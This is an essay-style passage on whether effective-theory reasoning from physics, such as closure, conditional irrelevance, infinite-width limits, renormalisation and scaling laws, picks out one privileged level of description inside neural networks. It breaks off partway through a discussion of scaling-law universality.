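# Does effective-theory reasoning single out one level of description inside neural networks?

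## Effective theories, levels of description and the parts of a neural network

An effective theory predicts well, within a stated range and error, while leaving out finer detail. The textbook example is a gas in a box, which can be described in two ways. One description lists the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers for each of the roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air at room temperature. The other uses pressure, volume and temperature. Each is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables and the laws relating them. The second description omits nearly everything in the first, but engineers still use it to design engines.

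People who study artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, would like something similar. A large language model computes its output from billions of numbers, and its developers can read every one of them and learn very little. Researchers therefore describe networks with other variables, such as neurons, features, circuits and algorithms. Do any of these form a level in the physicist's sense, and is one of them the right level? It is easy to assume that a yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, and much depends on whether it does.

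Physicists can explain why the short description of the gas works. First, molecular collisions and pressure changes happen on very different timescales, which physicists call scale separation. A molecule in ordinary air collides with another roughly every ten-billionth of a second, while a pressure difference needs about three ten-thousandths of a second to cross a ten-centimetre box. By then each molecule has collided a couple of million times, and its earlier path no longer matters to the pressure. Second, pressure sums an enormous number of small impacts, so their irregularities mostly average out. Third, the size of the remaining error is known. For N roughly independent molecules it shrinks as 1/√N, which for the litre of air comes to less than one part in a hundred billion.

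Even for a gas, an equation in terms of the coarse description alone can be derived only under certain conditions, which Robertson (2021) sets out in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* The starting state must contain no finely balanced correlations among the molecules. The equation then holds only for times shorter than the recurrence time, the immensely long wait before the molecules come back close to where they began.

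It is unclear whether networks have a comparable gap. Physicists can order the processes in a gas by length, time and energy. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) find several candidate orderings in networks, such as the stretch of text over which a variable stays stable, but no obvious single one. This complicates applying renormalisation, in which physicists repeatedly coarse-grain a system and track which quantities grow or fade in importance as they remove detail.

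### When a level predicts itself

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed states with fewer summary states. A small example shows the difference between good and bad summaries.

Suppose a system has two hidden states, a1 and a2, and an observer who cannot tell them apart records both as A. At each step the system either stays where it is or moves to B. If a1 and a2 both lead to B with probability 0.3, knowing the hidden state would not improve the observer's forecast of the next step. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 from a1 and 0.5 from a2, an observer who considers the two states equally likely will still forecast 0.3, though the true probability is always either 0.1 or 0.5. The forecast should now also take the system's history into account. After three steps without a move to B, the hidden state is a1 with a probability of about 85 per cent, so the forecast should drop to about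 0.16. In this second case, the probability of moving from A to B depends on information that the record A leaves out.

In general, when a system's next step depends only on its present state, a grouping of its detailed states has closure if any two states x and x′ in the same group have the same total probability of moving into any given group H. The present group is then enough to predict future groups, and lower-level detail adds nothing to the prediction. Outside toy systems, the condition is required to hold only up to a stated error.

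*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy gas that meets the condition exactly. The gas has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that count falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the left chamber. With 40 molecules, about a trillion arrangements reduce to 41 possible counts, and knowing the full arrangement would not improve forecasts of the count.

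The count in this example is closed because the molecules are interchangeable, not because of a gap in scale, and it would be closed with just two molecules. Scale separation is therefore one way to get closure but not the only one, and a network without a clear separation of scales might still have closed levels.

"Closed" can mean more than one thing, and Rosas and colleagues distinguish three versions. Informational closure is about forecasting. Write X for the detailed process and Z for its summary. Z is informationally closed if the past of Z carries as much information about the future of Z as the past of X does:

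I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Z is causally closed if an experimenter who sets Z has as much influence over Z's future as anyone could get by setting X. Software is the standard example. As the review *Emergence* (2025) notes, changing the code on a computer reliably controls the hardware, whatever individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues make this precise by grouping together all histories of X that give the same forecast for Z, then grouping histories of Z alone by the same rule. By their definition, Z is causally closed if the two groupings match.

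The groups of histories and the transitions among them form an abstract machine that generates the process. Z is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the machine for X.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always coincide. For summaries of the system's present state, both imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply them. One of their counterexamples has four states. States 1 and 3 lead with equal chance to 1 or 2, while states 2 and 4 lead with equal chance to 3 or 4. The upper-level record shows A for states 1 and 2 and B for states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. The machine for coin tosses has a single state, so it counts as a coarse-graining of any machine, and the record is computationally closed. Yet anyone who knows the hidden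 state can predict the next letter with certainty. A simple statistical law at the upper level is therefore poor evidence that lower-level details don't matter, and checking whether they do requires examining the lower level.

Rosas and colleagues also treat a neural network, though of an old and simple kind. A Hopfield network has n on–off neurons and stores m patterns in the strengths of the connections between them. Started near one of the patterns, it tends to settle into it, which makes it a model of memory. For each pattern μ one can compute an overlap Z^μ, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the present state resembles that pattern. The designer builds the connection strengths out of the patterns themselves, and it follows that the input to neuron j is

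h_j = Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ

where p_j^μ is the value of neuron j in pattern μ. The m overlaps thus fix the probabilities for the whole next state, and two firing states with the same overlaps have the same prospects.

This result is encouraging for attempts to describe a network above the level of its neurons, but it depends on the recipe for the connections. Training sets a language model's connections without such a recipe, so whether a given set of summary variables is closed is an empirical question. Rosas and colleagues concede that estimating their machines from data on large systems is difficult.

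### Conditional irrelevance

Philosophers of science have arrived at an idea closely related to closure by asking what makes an explanation acceptable. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls it conditional irrelevance. Suppose that changing a higher-level variable X would change some effect E, and so would changing the lower-level variables Y. The variables Y are irrelevant to E conditional on X if, once X is fixed, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value of X affects E.

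Woodward's running example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The exact shade of the target matters, because changing it from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. But given that the target is red, changing it from scarlet to maroon has no effect. The condition holds almost perfectly for a gas. Once the temperature, pressure and volume are fixed, the remaining differences among the molecules don't affect the gas's large-scale behavior, except in a set of arrangements with measure zero.

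The definition is always relative to an effect. The shade of red is irrelevant to the pecking but relevant to what a camera would record. Robertson, who builds on Woodward's account, concludes that particular facts are autonomous of the detail below them, but whole levels need not be. Evolutionary biology explains, without using quantum mechanics, why European robins migrate, but the mechanism by which they navigate requires a quantum-mechanical description. Similarly, a set of variables in a network could easily be closed with respect to one behaviour and far from closed with respect to another. In what follows, an autonomous level is one that is closed and whose laws hold under a wide range of changes below it. Anyone who claims to have found one should specify which effects it covers.

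People often use the more famous idea of multiple realizability in place of conditional irrelevance. Multiple realizability means that different lower-level arrangements can carry out the same higher-level function. For example, clocks can keep time with pendulums, springs or quartz crystals.

Multiple realizability is a much weaker condition than conditional irrelevance, as Woodward points out. It requires only that some lower-level differences leave the higher-level variable unchanged, while conditional irrelevance requires that none of those differences change the effect. State A in the example above has two realizers whatever their probabilities of leading to B, but it is closed only if those probabilities are equal. So the discovery that many different networks perform the same task does not show that any description of the task is closed. Minimal models also depend on the stronger condition.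 These are highly simplified models that explain because one can show that the detail they omit does not matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and earlier layers affect later ones through it.

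Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Millière and Buckner describe the steps in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token by the key of another to get a score for that pair, then scales and normalises the scores. The output for a token is the sum of all the tokens' values, each weighted by its score. Heads work in parallel within a layer, so a single layer can track several relations between words at once.

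A neuron, by contrast, is a hidden unit of the network that works on one token at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the result and adds them back into the stream.

The weights are the multipliers in all of these sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations (the outputs of the neurons and the contents of the residual stream) change with every text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, has 175 billion weights, about 4.7 million neurons, and 96 layers with 96 attention heads each. Its residual stream holds 12,288 numbers per token.

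Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle to a theory of networks is complexity rather than opacity. Like the list of molecules, the full list of weights and activations is exact but useless for most purposes.

Four levels above that list have serious supporters:

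- Neurons. The variables are the outputs of single units, and the weights between units supply the laws.
- Features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a passage is in French. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations, which is to say a particular weighted combination of many neurons.
- Circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable task. The description leaves out the rest of the network.
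- Algorithms. The variables are the steps of a procedure, stated without reference to the components that carry it out.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks by their internal mechanisms, which it describes in terms of features, circuits and algorithms. The field has become quite good at finding these. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list neurons, features, circuits and population structures among the things it has found, and observe that attention is now shifting to how these support an explanation.

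The four do not form a neat hierarchy. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels form a neater one, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats them as successive coarse-grainings. The algorithmic level groups all physical implementations that execute the same algorithm, and the computational level groups all algorithms that compute the same function. Each step up only discards distinctions. A circuit selects some of a network's parts, whereas Marr's levels would summarise all of them. Moving from neurons to features may even increase the number of variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers suspect networks represent more features than they have neurons, using directions that overlap slightly. "Higher" is therefore an imprecise term here. The test of closure still applies, with the network's later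 layers or output taking the place of the future.

### From an autonomous level to a privileged one

The argument that would single out one of these levels runs in three steps:

1. Some higher-level description of a network is insensitive to the detail below it.
2. So explanations at that level are legitimate, and need no supplement from below.
3. So that level is privileged.

A privileged level is better than its rivals by a standard that does not depend on the question someone is asking. Privilege is a stronger claim than autonomy because it relates a level to every other level a researcher might have used, whereas autonomy relates it only to the detail underneath.

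The inference from insensitivity to legitimacy is sound if "insensitive" means closed, or conditionally irrelevant, for the effect in question, but not if it means something weaker. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which experimenters switched off many attention heads in trained language models without much effect on important kinds of performance. These results show that some detail does not matter, but an explanation needs the variables that capture the detail that does, and the results do not identify them.

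When Woodward calls a higher-level explanation legitimate, he claims only that it is no worse than the lower-level one, even if someone could produce the lower-level one. He thinks that in much of psychology, neurobiological variables still matter after the psychological ones are fixed. In such cases, an explanation that mixes the levels is better than a purely psychological one.

Showing that a level is legitimate doesn't by itself show that it is privileged, because several levels can be closed at once. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker moving at random over a network. The nodes form communities, with strong links within each and weak links between them. Suppose there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. The walker's current community predicts which community it will be in later, and knowing the exact node doesn't improve the forecast. The size of the community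 also predicts its own future, even without the community's identity. The full record of nodes predicts its own future too. These three levels are nested and all closed, so closure doesn't single out the community level.

The coarsest summary, which assigns every state the same label, is also closed, because it predicts itself perfectly, but it carries no information about the system. A stream of pure noise attached to the system passes the test too. Rosas and colleagues, who worked out this mathematics of closure, remove such cases by comparing the abstract machines behind the summaries and counting levels that perform the same computation as one. This generally still leaves a lattice, an ordered family of closed levels running from fine to coarse. They propose the whole family as the blueprint of the system and do not use closure to single out one level.

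The argument needs a further premise, such as that a given network has only one nontrivial closed level apart from the raw list of weights and activations. This could be true, but only a search among rival levels would show it. That search would be large, since the states of even a ten-state system can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

Another version would rank the levels, perhaps by the quality of the explanations they provide. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that the usual standards can produce such a ranking, at least if causal explanation consists in showing what would change under interventions. She argues that those standards recommend explanations either at too low a level or at a level so high that the explanation is nearly vacuous. Woodward answers that the second problem comes from lumping together causes that an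 experimenter could vary separately. He is willing to concede some of the larger point, though, and sees no need to show that higher-level explanations would be better if one set aside human limitations.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) summarises work by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, who also rank levels numerically, by their effective information, and find that "macro can beat micro". Effective information is the number of bits a system's next state gives about its current state when the current state is set at random, with every state equally likely. Suppose a system moves at random among three of its four states but stays in the fourth if it starts there. The detailed description scores 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states into one raises the score to 1 bit, because the resulting two-state system is perfectly predictable.

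The upper level scores higher only because the two levels were weighted differently. Giving the two lumps equal probability raises the solitary state's probability from one quarter to one half. With those same probabilities, the detailed description also scores exactly one bit. Anyone who uses this result to argue for a privileged level must therefore defend the choice of weighting.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for a privileged level or a single natural way to divide a network into parts. They argue that different decompositions serve different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They cite causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a simple model give the same results as the matching interventions on a network. They see support in this method because it allows high-level and low-level descriptions to serve different goals. Much of their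 case, however, comes from biology and neuroscience, where organs, cells and molecules all have their own sciences. That is a good reason to expect several useful levels in networks too, but a particular network could still have one closed level and no serious alternative.

Four questions bring the dispute down to cases:

1. What are the variables, and what laws relate them? A catalogue of parts without laws is not yet a level of description.
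2. How well do the laws predict without help from below? An answer should give an error and a range of inputs, and should name the effect.
3. What lower-level variation leaves the laws unchanged? Candidates include a fresh training run from a different random start, a wider network, or the removal of components.
4. Does a rival level pass equally well? Good answers about laws, prediction and variation establish an autonomous level at most. For a privileged one, the rivals must fail, or must lose by a standard that stays put when somebody asks about a different behaviour of the same network.

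## Very wide networks, where an effective theory can be derived

For very wide networks, theorists can calculate the laws of a higher level from the level below, much as physicists calculate the behaviour of a gas from its molecules. The calculation covers all the networks that one random procedure could have produced. It is harder to say whether it helps us understand one particular trained network.

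The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which each neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below. Its width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth L is the number of layers. Before training, its weights are random.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Suppose every weight comes independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance C_W/n, where the programmer chooses the constant C_W. Dividing by n stops the sums from growing as the layers get wider.

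For a fixed input, each neuron in the first layer sums fixed numbers multiplied by Gaussian weights, so the sum is exactly Gaussian. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which depend on random weights. For any fixed values of those outputs, each second-layer sum is again Gaussian, with variance C_W times the average squared output of the first layer. This average runs over n independent neurons, so it varies less from one random network to the next as n grows. At infinite width it is the same for every network, so the second-layer sums are Gaussian even when the first-layer outputs vary, and they are independent of one another. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

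The argument also shows that the sums for any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, so its covariance K(x, x′), or kernel, determines it completely. The kernel measures how similarly random networks respond to two inputs x and x′. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, treats the result as a version of the central limit theorem and compares it with the limit in which physicists derive the gas laws.

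The kernel of layer ℓ determines the kernel of the next layer:

K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_W × average of σ(z)σ(z′)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, and the average is over Gaussian z and z′ with the covariances of layer ℓ. The kernel is therefore closed, with layers in place of time steps. Knowing every weight up to layer ℓ would not improve the prediction of the next kernel.

For one common nonlinearity the recursion takes a single line. A ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Since the sums are symmetric around zero, this removes exactly half of their average square, and the variance of the signal obeys

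K_(ℓ+1) = (C_W/2) K_ℓ

At C_W = 2 the variance stays the same from layer to layer. At 1.8 each layer multiplies it by 0.9, so about 0.5 per cent remains after 50 layers. At 2.2 it grows about 117-fold over 50 layers. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) call the balanced setting critical, a physics term for a system on the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Away from this setting, deep networks are hard to train because their signals vanish or explode.

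Other nonlinearities fall into a few families, which the book calls universality classes. For smooth functions such as tanh and sine, the variance at the critical setting shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/ℓ, and the finer shape of the curve hardly matters. Some functions, including the once-popular sigmoid, have no critical setting at all. This grouping is universality in the physicists' sense, and here theorists can show by calculation which details don't matter.

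### What the neural tangent kernel adds

So far the network has learned nothing. Training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the network's output for input x′ is f(x′), the correct answer is y′, and training takes one small step of size η to reduce half the squared error on that example. The output for some other input x then changes by approximately

−η Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′)

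where Θ(x, x′) multiplies the sensitivity of f(x) to each weight by the sensitivity of f(x′) to the same weight, and adds up the products. This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a lesson about x′ carries over to x.

In the standard infinite-width limit, Θ does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training, unlike in an ordinary network. The errors on the training examples then obey a linear equation and split into independent patterns, each of which decays as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ, so one can calculate the whole training curve before training the network. The end result matches kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts by weighting training examples according to their similarity to the new one. Simon and colleagues report that the theory also accurately predicts the test error of such networks once it accounts for the structure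 of the input data.

This description needs far fewer numbers than a list of the network's weights. For N inputs, the two kernels together contain N(N + 1) numbers, which is about a million for 1,000 inputs, however many weights the network has. Together with the correct answers for the training examples, these numbers determine the average and spread of the predictions across random starts, but the prediction of any one network also depends on its starting weights.

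### Why the standard limit learns no features

The neural tangent kernel stays constant because training barely changes each neuron, which also makes the limit a poor model of practice. One example is a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the sum of its n neurons' contributions divided by √n. The output's sensitivity to any one neuron's incoming weights is of order 1/√n, so a training step changes that neuron's activity by about 1/√n. This change is multiplied by another 1/√n in the output, so each neuron changes the output by only about 1/n. But the n changes all reduce the error, so they add up to a change of order one. In a layer a million neurons wide, each neuron's activity needs to change by only about a thousandth.

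At infinite width, the network fits its data while its hidden neurons respond to every input just as they did before training. Their features stay random, and training only reweights them. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues note that it often leads to overestimates of how much data a network needs, though they also cite evidence that language models come close to it during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model.

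The features can change even at infinite width if one divides the output by n instead of √n and raises the learning rate to match, because each neuron then has to move by an amount of order one to have the same effect on the output. This rich regime first appeared in theories of networks with one hidden layer, and the maximal update parameterization extends it to networks of any depth.

A 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, reproduced by Simon and colleagues, shows the contrast at a finite width of 200. The network has to imitate a smaller one with three hidden neurons, on two-dimensional inputs. When the experimenters multiply the network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the small network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the error still falls, but the weights barely move. Someone who looked only at the error could easily miss that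 only the first network had found the structure of the task.

The two limits also have different higher-level variables. In the lazy regime, a fixed kernel is enough. In the rich regime, for a network with one hidden layer, the variable is the distribution of weights across neurons, and the theory describes how this distribution evolves without tracking individual neurons. So very wide networks have no single effective theory, and which one applies depends on how the output scales with width.

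Theorists face a similar choice when they take depth to infinity. In networks with a residual stream, such as transformers, they can scale each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The stream changes smoothly from layer to layer with 1/L but wanders randomly with 1/√L, and transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit matters more.

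The rich limit has at least one practical success. Under the maximal update parameterization, the best learning rate for a small transformer is also nearly the best for a much wider one, so engineers can tune the small model and use the same learning rate for the large one. The theory behind this describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

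### Correcting for finite width

Roberts and Yaida repair the standard limit differently. They keep its scaling and treat the finite width of real networks as a small correction. If p is the probability distribution of the trained network's outputs, they write

p = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …

where p₀ is the infinite-width answer, and they compute the first correction. Physicists use the same method for particles that interact weakly. At order 1/n the neurons are no longer independent, the hidden features respond to the data, and the result depends on the training algorithm, as it does in practice but not in the lazy limit.

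The expansion's error depends on the ratio L/n, not on n alone, because fluctuations accumulate from layer to layer. In a ReLU network, the average squared output of a layer is exactly K/2 at infinite width, but at finite width it varies from one random network to another. The squared output of a single neuron has a variance five times the square of its mean, so the average over n neurons has a relative variance of 5/n. Each further layer multiplies the signal by another random factor of this kind, so after L layers the relative variance is about 5L/n.

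With 20 layers of 1,000 neurons this comes to 0.1, which means that the signal's variance typically differs by about 32 per cent between random starts. With 200 layers the correction would be as large as the quantity it corrects. For tanh the coefficient is 2/3 instead of 5, but the dependence on L/n is the same. Adding neurons to a layer makes the averages more reliable, as adding molecules to a gas always does, but adding layers makes them less reliable.

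Roberts and Yaida distinguish three ranges of L/n. When L/n is close to zero, the network behaves as if it had no depth and learns no features. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction should describe the network well. When it is large, networks with different starting weights differ so much that no effective description exists. Feature learning and random fluctuation both grow with L/n, so the ratio needs to be above zero but not too large. GPT-3's ratio is about 0.008, taking the size of its residual stream as the width. That seems to fall in the middle range, although the book's calculations mostly concern multilayer perceptrons, and a transformer's residual stream changes how large the ratio can be before the description fails.

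Roberts and Yaida explain that they checked their formulas numerically but left the comparisons out of their book because readers can easily run their own. The formulas give the expected order of the error, which few other descriptions of networks do, but the book doesn't report a measured error for a realistic trained network.

The corrected theory also takes more numbers to describe. The count grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs instead of the square, so doubling the inputs multiplies it by 16. A finite network has a longer effective description than an infinite one despite having fewer weights, so counting weights is a bad way to judge how complicated a network's behaviour is.

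Feature learning doesn't need finite width, though this expansion might suggest it does. It also occurs in the rich limit, where an infinite network is scaled differently. Simon and colleagues propose more broadly that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, finite size should save computation but generally make performance worse. A general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained any other way would refute the hypothesis, but feature learning isn't such a benefit because infinite networks can have it too.

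### What an average over networks leaves out

These theories do well on the tests of an autonomous level. They have explicit variables and laws, and the laws still hold when the weights are redrawn, the width changes, or the nonlinearity is replaced by another from the same family. They mostly describe averages over random initializations: the size of signals, the similarity of responses to different inputs, the course of training, and the expected test error.

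Someone who asks how one trained network recognises a French sentence wants to explain a different effect. Two training runs might solve the task with different sets of neurons connected in different ways, and a theory of the ensemble would give both the same description. For this question, the weights still matter after the kernels are fixed. Roberts may well be right that the weights of a model like GPT-3 are the wrong variables for understanding why it gives a particular output, but it doesn't follow that the kernels are the right ones.

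In the lazy limit, the hidden features are random, so training has built no circuits in the hidden layers. Features and circuits therefore explain least in the limit where the higher level is easiest to derive. The rich limit is more promising because groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data. However, a distribution over neurons describes how many neurons play each role, and researchers still have to find out what those roles are.

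### Renormalisation without a ruler

The book's layer-by-layer calculation resembles renormalisation. At each step, the theorist averages over the neurons of one layer and keeps only the resulting distribution for the next layer. A quantity is called relevant if it grows under repeated steps and irrelevant if it shrinks. The finite-width corrections are relevant because their effect grows with depth.

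Physicists usually merge neighbouring atoms into blocks instead. This requires knowing which atoms are neighbours, but the neurons in a layer have no positions. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) constructs positions for them. The paper studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. It uses the curvature of the training error to calculate how strongly each pair of neurons interacts, then arranges the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together. The interaction weakens steadily with distance along this line, but not when the neurons are arranged at random.

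The steady weakening is not very surprising, because the ordering is designed to produce something like it. The exponents that the theory predicts for how the transition scales are a better test, and they agree with direct measurements to within 1 to 10 per cent. Rescaling by the predicted exponent also brings the transition curves of seven versions of the task onto a single curve. This is good evidence that renormalisation can work in at least one small setting, though again for statistics gathered over many training runs.

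Greenspan and colleagues want to make renormalisation a tool for interpretability, an approach they call scale-aware interpretability. They distinguish implicit from explicit renormalisation. Implicit renormalisation is the coarse-graining a network does itself as it learns to keep some patterns in its data and ignore others. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages, settling the overall composition before the textures. Explicit renormalisation is the coarse-graining a researcher applies afterwards, for instance by grouping neurons or keeping only the strongest patterns in a kernel. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes also do this, since a larger one may split a general "scientist" feature into features for Einstein and Turing.

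Both processes have a cutoff, the finest detail they resolve. A network's cutoff reflects its limited size, data and training. The researcher's cutoff might be the number of groups or features in the chosen method. Greenspan and colleagues want the researcher's cutoff to be no finer than the network's, so that the analysis doesn't include distinctions the network never learned. They also want coarse-graining to preserve locality, meaning that parts close together by some suitable measure should interact more strongly than distant ones. Without locality, a shorter description could be as complicated as the original.

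The aim is a guarantee. Write c for the coarse variables that an analysis keeps, u for the detail that it discards as irrelevant, and X for some behaviour of interest, such as whether the network deceives its user. The guarantee would be that, for any permitted change δ to the discarded detail,

|X(c, u + δ) − X(c, u)| ≤ ε

This is conditional irrelevance with a stated error, and much of the difficulty is that it has to hold in the worst case. Analysts often discard directions in which a network's activations vary little, but a direction can vary little on ordinary text and still have a strong effect when something unusual moves it. If X = c + 100u and u is nearly always close to zero, dropping u adds almost no error on average, yet moving u by one unit changes X by 100. An argument based on averages, like the one for gas pressure, would miss the rare failures that safety researchers worry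 about. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version of the guarantee is more attainable. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour.

Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that networks lack both an obvious ordering by scale and an agreed notion of distance. After each coarse-graining, physicists rescale their units so that they can compare the new description with the old, but nobody yet knows what principle should govern this step in networks. Networks may also lack fixed points, the descriptions that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. In physics, fixed points explain why very different materials can behave identically at large scales. Without them there may be no natural place to stop, and Greenspan and colleagues expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely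 would end in meaningless noise. They would stop at the scale of the behaviour they want to measure.

That is a sensible rule for building a tool, but it makes the level of description depend on the question. Greenspan and colleagues also expect no single canonical scheme for implicit renormalisation, though they hope that different schemes will sometimes lead to similar descriptions, as often happens in physics. If that happened across many behaviours of the same network, it would be a much better argument for a privileged level than closure alone. For now the agenda is a proposal, and its central general-purpose tool does not exist.

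### A physics and a biology of deep learning

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory of training "learning mechanics" and want it to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Learning mechanics would provide quantitative laws for aggregates, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size and data. Interpretability would describe the particular features and circuits that training produces. A psychology of models, at a higher level than both, would study their capabilities, personalities and goals.

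Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when and why these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability gives theorists definite structures to explain. Simon and colleagues compare the role of learning mechanics to that of evolution in biology, because it would explain how the mechanisms inside networks arose.

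The connection between the two fields is still mostly a plan, though the comparison is attractive. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems, and they expect learning mechanics alone to be too low-level for questions about meaning. They think we will probably need to study all three levels. So the people with the best claim to have derived an effective theory of neural networks do not present its level of description as the only right one.

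## Scaling laws that ignore architectural detail

The best-known laws about whole networks came from measurement, and theorists still disagree about why they hold. A neural scaling law relates the loss of trained networks to their size, their training data or the computing power spent on them. A language model's loss is its average surprise at the next token, calculated as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If N is the number of weights, or parameters, the usual form is

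L = A/N^α + E

The floor E is the loss that remains however large the network is, mainly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The coefficient A sets how far above the floor the loss is for a network of a given size, and the exponent α sets how fast that gap shrinks as the network grows. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of parameters always removes about 7 per cent of the gap. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Hooke.

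The formula has no terms for neurons, features or circuits. If the exponent also stayed the same when engineers changed the architecture, much internal detail would be irrelevant to how loss improves with scale.

### The early measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on larger and larger subsets of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. With very little data, the networks did no better than guessing. With more data, the error followed a power law. For translation models of a fixed size, a power law plus a constant fitted the measurements to within 0.6 per cent.

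The exponents varied from about 0.07 to 0.35 between domains but hardly at all between architectures in the same domain. On word prediction, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.066 for both LSTMs and recurrent highway networks. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, and recurrent highway networks update their memory quite differently. Doubling the depth of the LSTMs made them about 1.5 per cent less accurate but did not change their exponent.

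The exponent did depend on how the experimenters scored the networks. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when an error meant a wrong first guess and 0.49 when an error meant the right answer was not among the top five guesses.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed power laws, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers and a residual stream 4,288 wide came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a stream 1,600 wide. The researchers attached no fundamental meaning to the power laws' coefficients, which depend on how the text is split into tokens.

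These results depend on two choices. First, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. When they counted those too, depth seemed to matter a good deal. Second, their formula had no floor, meaning a minimum loss that remains however large the network is, and leaving it out can change the exponent considerably. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), known as the Chinchilla study, fitted the loss for unlimited data as 406.4/N^0.34 + 1.69, where N is the number of parameters and 1.69 is the floor. By that formula, going from a million parameters to a billion lowers the loss from about 5.40 to 2.04. A power law without a floor, drawn through those two points, would have an exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.34. Two papers can therefore report different exponents even if they agree on the loss of every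 network.

### Universality, from boiling liquids to language models

Physics has a well-understood case of exponents that don't depend on a system's details. When a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed container, their densities converge until they are equal at a critical temperature T_c. Just below T_c, the difference shrinks as (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.326. Xenon reaches its critical point at about 17 °C and water at about 374 °C, but β is the same for both. It is also the same for magnets whose atoms can point in only two directions, where it describes how the magnetisation disappears.

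Numbers like β are critical exponents, and systems that share them form a universality class. Renormalisation explains why these systems have the same exponents. Coarse-graining takes their descriptions to the same fixed point, which determines the exponents. The exponents also depend on the number of spatial dimensions (in two dimensions β is 1/8) and the symmetry of the system. The chemistry of the substance affects the critical temperature and the coefficients.

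Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models form a universality class too. General properties, such as the softmax function that produces a model's output, would fix the exponents. Architecture and data would change only the coefficients. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

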